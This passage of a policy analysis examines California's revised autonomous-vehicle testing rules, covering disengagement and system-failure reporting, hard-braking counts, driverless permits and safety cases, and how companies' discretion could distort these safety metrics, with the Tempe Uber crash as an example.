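If a driver brakes as a precaution when a cyclist glances over her shoulder, and engineers later find that the software was about to slow down, nothing malfunctioned. Under the new rule, the company doesn't report the takeover. This is an improvement for cautious drivers, because the old rule could be read as counting it.

In the second case, a camera fails while the car is traveling at 45 mph. An alarm sounds, but the driver takes three seconds to respond, and the car travels about 200 feet in that time. The company has to report this takeover because the driver was responding to a malfunction, but the required entry would be the same if the driver had responded in half a second. Sensor data from before the event could reveal the delay, but the DMV has to request it and can ask for no more than 30 seconds.

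The rule is less clear if the driver never responds and the camera recovers. One sentence in the California DMV's text requires a report when a test driver takes over, and the next requires reports of "all" system failures. In its reasons, the agency adopts the narrower reading, saying that the requirement "applies only to instances where a test driver takes over". A failure that the driver misses therefore improves the company's figures, as it did under the old rule.

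In the third and most troubling case, a car begins a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, and the driver stops it. Every sensor works and the software runs as written, but its engineers wrote it badly. On a narrow reading, nothing has malfunctioned, so the company has nothing to report. On a broader reading, software that turns into traffic isn't driving reliably, so its performance is "degraded". The list of causes supports the broader reading because it includes software issues and the actions of other road users. The company first decides whether to report the takeover, and if it decides not to, the DMV may never learn of it.

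| Takeover | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution near a cyclist | Reportable only if safety required it | Not reportable |
| Late response to a failed camera | Reportable | Reportable, but without the delay |
| Rescue from a bad left turn | Reportable | Depends on the meaning of "malfunction" |

The Tempe crash shows why this definition matters. Uber's software failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path because of its design, not because a part had broken. If Rafaela Vasquez had been watching and braked in time, the old California rule would have counted her takeover because safety required it. On the narrow reading of the new rule, Uber could have left it out.

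In the earlier example, two companies each had the same ten takeovers over 5,000 miles. No alarm sounded during any of them, so under the new rule a company that reports only technical faults would report none. A company that also counts the four drifts toward parked vehicles, the two cases of late braking and the red light the car didn't respond to would report seven, or 1.4 per 1,000 miles. Under the old rule, the rates in that example ranged from 0.6 to 2.0 per 1,000 miles, depending on how the company filed.

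The new rule restricts one way of reducing the count. Companies have to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't omit a failure because the car would have avoided a crash in a simulated replay. But a company can still decide that the software did not malfunction. The DMV could reduce this discretion by publishing examples and stating whether a bad driving decision counts as a malfunction.

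The state no longer gives employers a reason to discourage safety drivers from taking over as a precaution. Employers may still have their own reasons, such as an internal target for miles per takeover, and the rule doesn't prohibit judging drivers by such a target.

### The new count and the driverless permit

System failures may matter more to a company than disengagements did, because an application to test without a driver must include the mileage, the number of system failures in the previous year, and everything that contributed to each failure. In 2018 the DMV had declined to require a year of disengagement data for these applications.

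The rules don't set a maximum number of failures, but the DMV can refuse a permit if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk. A company with many failures can't be sure how the agency will judge them, so the company has a reason to classify doubtful cases as something else.

A company testing ordinary cars must drive the required 50,000 miles with a safety driver throughout the area and conditions where it wants to test without one. According to the California DMV, the company must then complete another 50,000 miles of driverless testing before it applies for commercial deployment. Ten cars averaging 25 mph could cover 50,000 miles in five weeks of eight-hour weekday shifts. Waymo's test cars covered that distance every five or six days in 2025.

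Fifty thousand miles is long enough to expose frequent errors but not rare ones. If a company records no system failures over that distance, the true rate could still be as high as one per 17,000 miles, at the 95 percent confidence level. Crashes are even less informative. If a test car and driver matched Templeton's rough figure for an ordinary motorist, one minor collision every 100,000 miles, they would complete the 50,000 miles without a collision about 61 percent of the time. A pair that crashed twice as often would still avoid a collision 37 percent of the time.

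A minimum distance gives drivers little reason to avoid taking over, because a takeover loses only a few yards of automated driving. But it rewards a company for keeping its cars on the road, which can mean longer shifts or one person per car, as at Uber. A company could also collect most of its miles on easy streets. The rule requires testing throughout the intended area, but it doesn't specify how many miles must come from the difficult parts.

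### Crashes and hard braking

Crash reports give companies a better incentive than takeover counts, because an early takeover can't worsen a company's crash figure and may improve it by preventing a crash. California requires companies to give it the full crash report they send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator. If the federal government withdraws its reporting order, California still requires companies to follow the June 2025 version.

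Crashes are too rare to give the DMV early warning, and many have little to do with the software's mistakes. A crash record also reflects the car and the safety driver together, so a good one may come from an excellent driver compensating for poor software or an inattentive driver getting lucky. A company can improve its record by choosing quieter roads or by making its software so hesitant that it disrupts other traffic.

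Hard braking is more common than crashes and may reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. Companies have to report what the software identified as the reason for braking. One of the categories is "no recognized object", which could show how often a car brakes for false alarms.

But the easiest way to reduce hard braking is to make the software brake less hard, as Uber did before the Tempe crash. Its car hardly braked before hitting Herzberg, so Uber would have had no hard braking to report, even though the car should have made an emergency stop. Hard-braking counts need to be read alongside crashes and near misses, because on their own they favor the design that failed in Tempe.

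The rule also covers only braking by the ADS, so if the safety driver brakes first, the company has no braking event to report. This could encourage earlier takeovers, whereas critics feared that the disengagement rate would delay them. Because of the speed limit, a company that tests on 25 mph streets also reports no hard braking there, even if its cars often stop suddenly for pedestrians.

### Safety cases

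A safety case is a company's written argument, with evidence, that its operation is acceptably safe. California now requires companies to describe theirs even when they test with a safety driver. They have to explain how they test their software, manage risks and investigate incidents, and the DMV may consult outside experts. Uber had no formal safety plan before the Tempe crash, so this rule would at least have made it write one.

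In a safety case, a company could explain what disengagement counts leave out, such as why one driver is enough, how it checks that the driver is watching, and what happens if the driver misses a failure. Koopman and Osyk asked for this kind of reasoning.

California's list of required elements is weaker on this point. None of its 14 headings, from vehicle design to cybersecurity, specifically covers how often safety drivers miss hazards. Other sections require companies to train their test drivers and use only people who are monitoring the car or are otherwise aware of the situation. Companies must also describe how they assess and reduce fatigue in remote drivers, who control a car from elsewhere. They don't have to do this for the person in the seat of an ordinary test car, although truck drivers must follow limits on working hours.

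A company applying for a permit writes its own argument and chooses the evidence for it. The California DMV asks for a description of the evidence instead of all of it, because the full material could be long and highly technical. That is reasonable for a small agency, but it makes selective evidence harder to detect. Outside experts could check a sample of the underlying data, especially the data behind any claim about how reliably safety drivers intervene. The monthly reports can't confirm such a claim, because they omit failures that nobody caught.

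### Measuring the safety driver

Koopman's proposal to measure the safety of the testing would supply the missing information about how often safety drivers respond late or not at all. Such a measure would reward drivers for paying attention and braking promptly. Taking over too early would not hurt the score, so drivers worried about a bad score would lean toward taking over too early rather than too late, which is the safer mistake.

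A company would first have to find the failures its drivers missed. Suppose two companies each have 20 such failures in a month. One searches all its logs and finds all 20, while the other searches a quarter of its logs and finds five, so the less careful company looks four times better. To make the figures comparable, both would have to report how much driving they had reviewed, and an outsider would need to repeat some of the search.

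Companies could also define "late" so that few responses qualify. In the Tempe crash, a company could measure the driver's response time from when the radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, or from when the software first recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. Under the second definition, several seconds of inattention would not count against the driver. It would be fairer to measure from when an attentive person could have recognized the danger, but somebody has to judge when that was.

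Planted test events avoid part of this problem, because the company knows how many there were and when each began. If a group of drivers misses 8 of 100 events, their true miss rate is probably between about 4 and 15 percent. The company would need many more events to show a modest improvement. The company could also lower the miss rate by making the events easy to spot or telling drivers when to expect them, so an outsider should choose their timing and difficulty.

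Templeton's four classes of takeover measure the software more than the driver. They separate takeovers that prevented a collision from those that prevented a traffic violation, kept the car from blocking traffic, or were unnecessary. If companies published the classes separately, engineers would get credit for eliminating dangerous mistakes, and the unnecessary takeovers of cautious drivers would add only to the last class. A bad left turn would count even if no part had malfunctioned.

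The weakness of Templeton's method is again the simulation, because a company could classify a necessary takeover as needless by assuming that a pedestrian would have stopped or an oncoming driver would have braked. California avoids this problem by ignoring simulated outcomes when the system has failed, but its rule then depends on the definition of a malfunction. Templeton's method would work better if companies had to keep the sensor recordings and let an independent reviewer replay a random sample, including takeovers the companies had classified as needless.

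The classes would also expose Koopman's hypothetical red light, but only if the driver took over. If the driver let the car go through the empty intersection, there would be no takeover to classify. California's police notices could catch that violation, but only if an officer were watching the intersection late at night. The state's rules make test drivers responsible for obeying traffic law even in autonomous mode.
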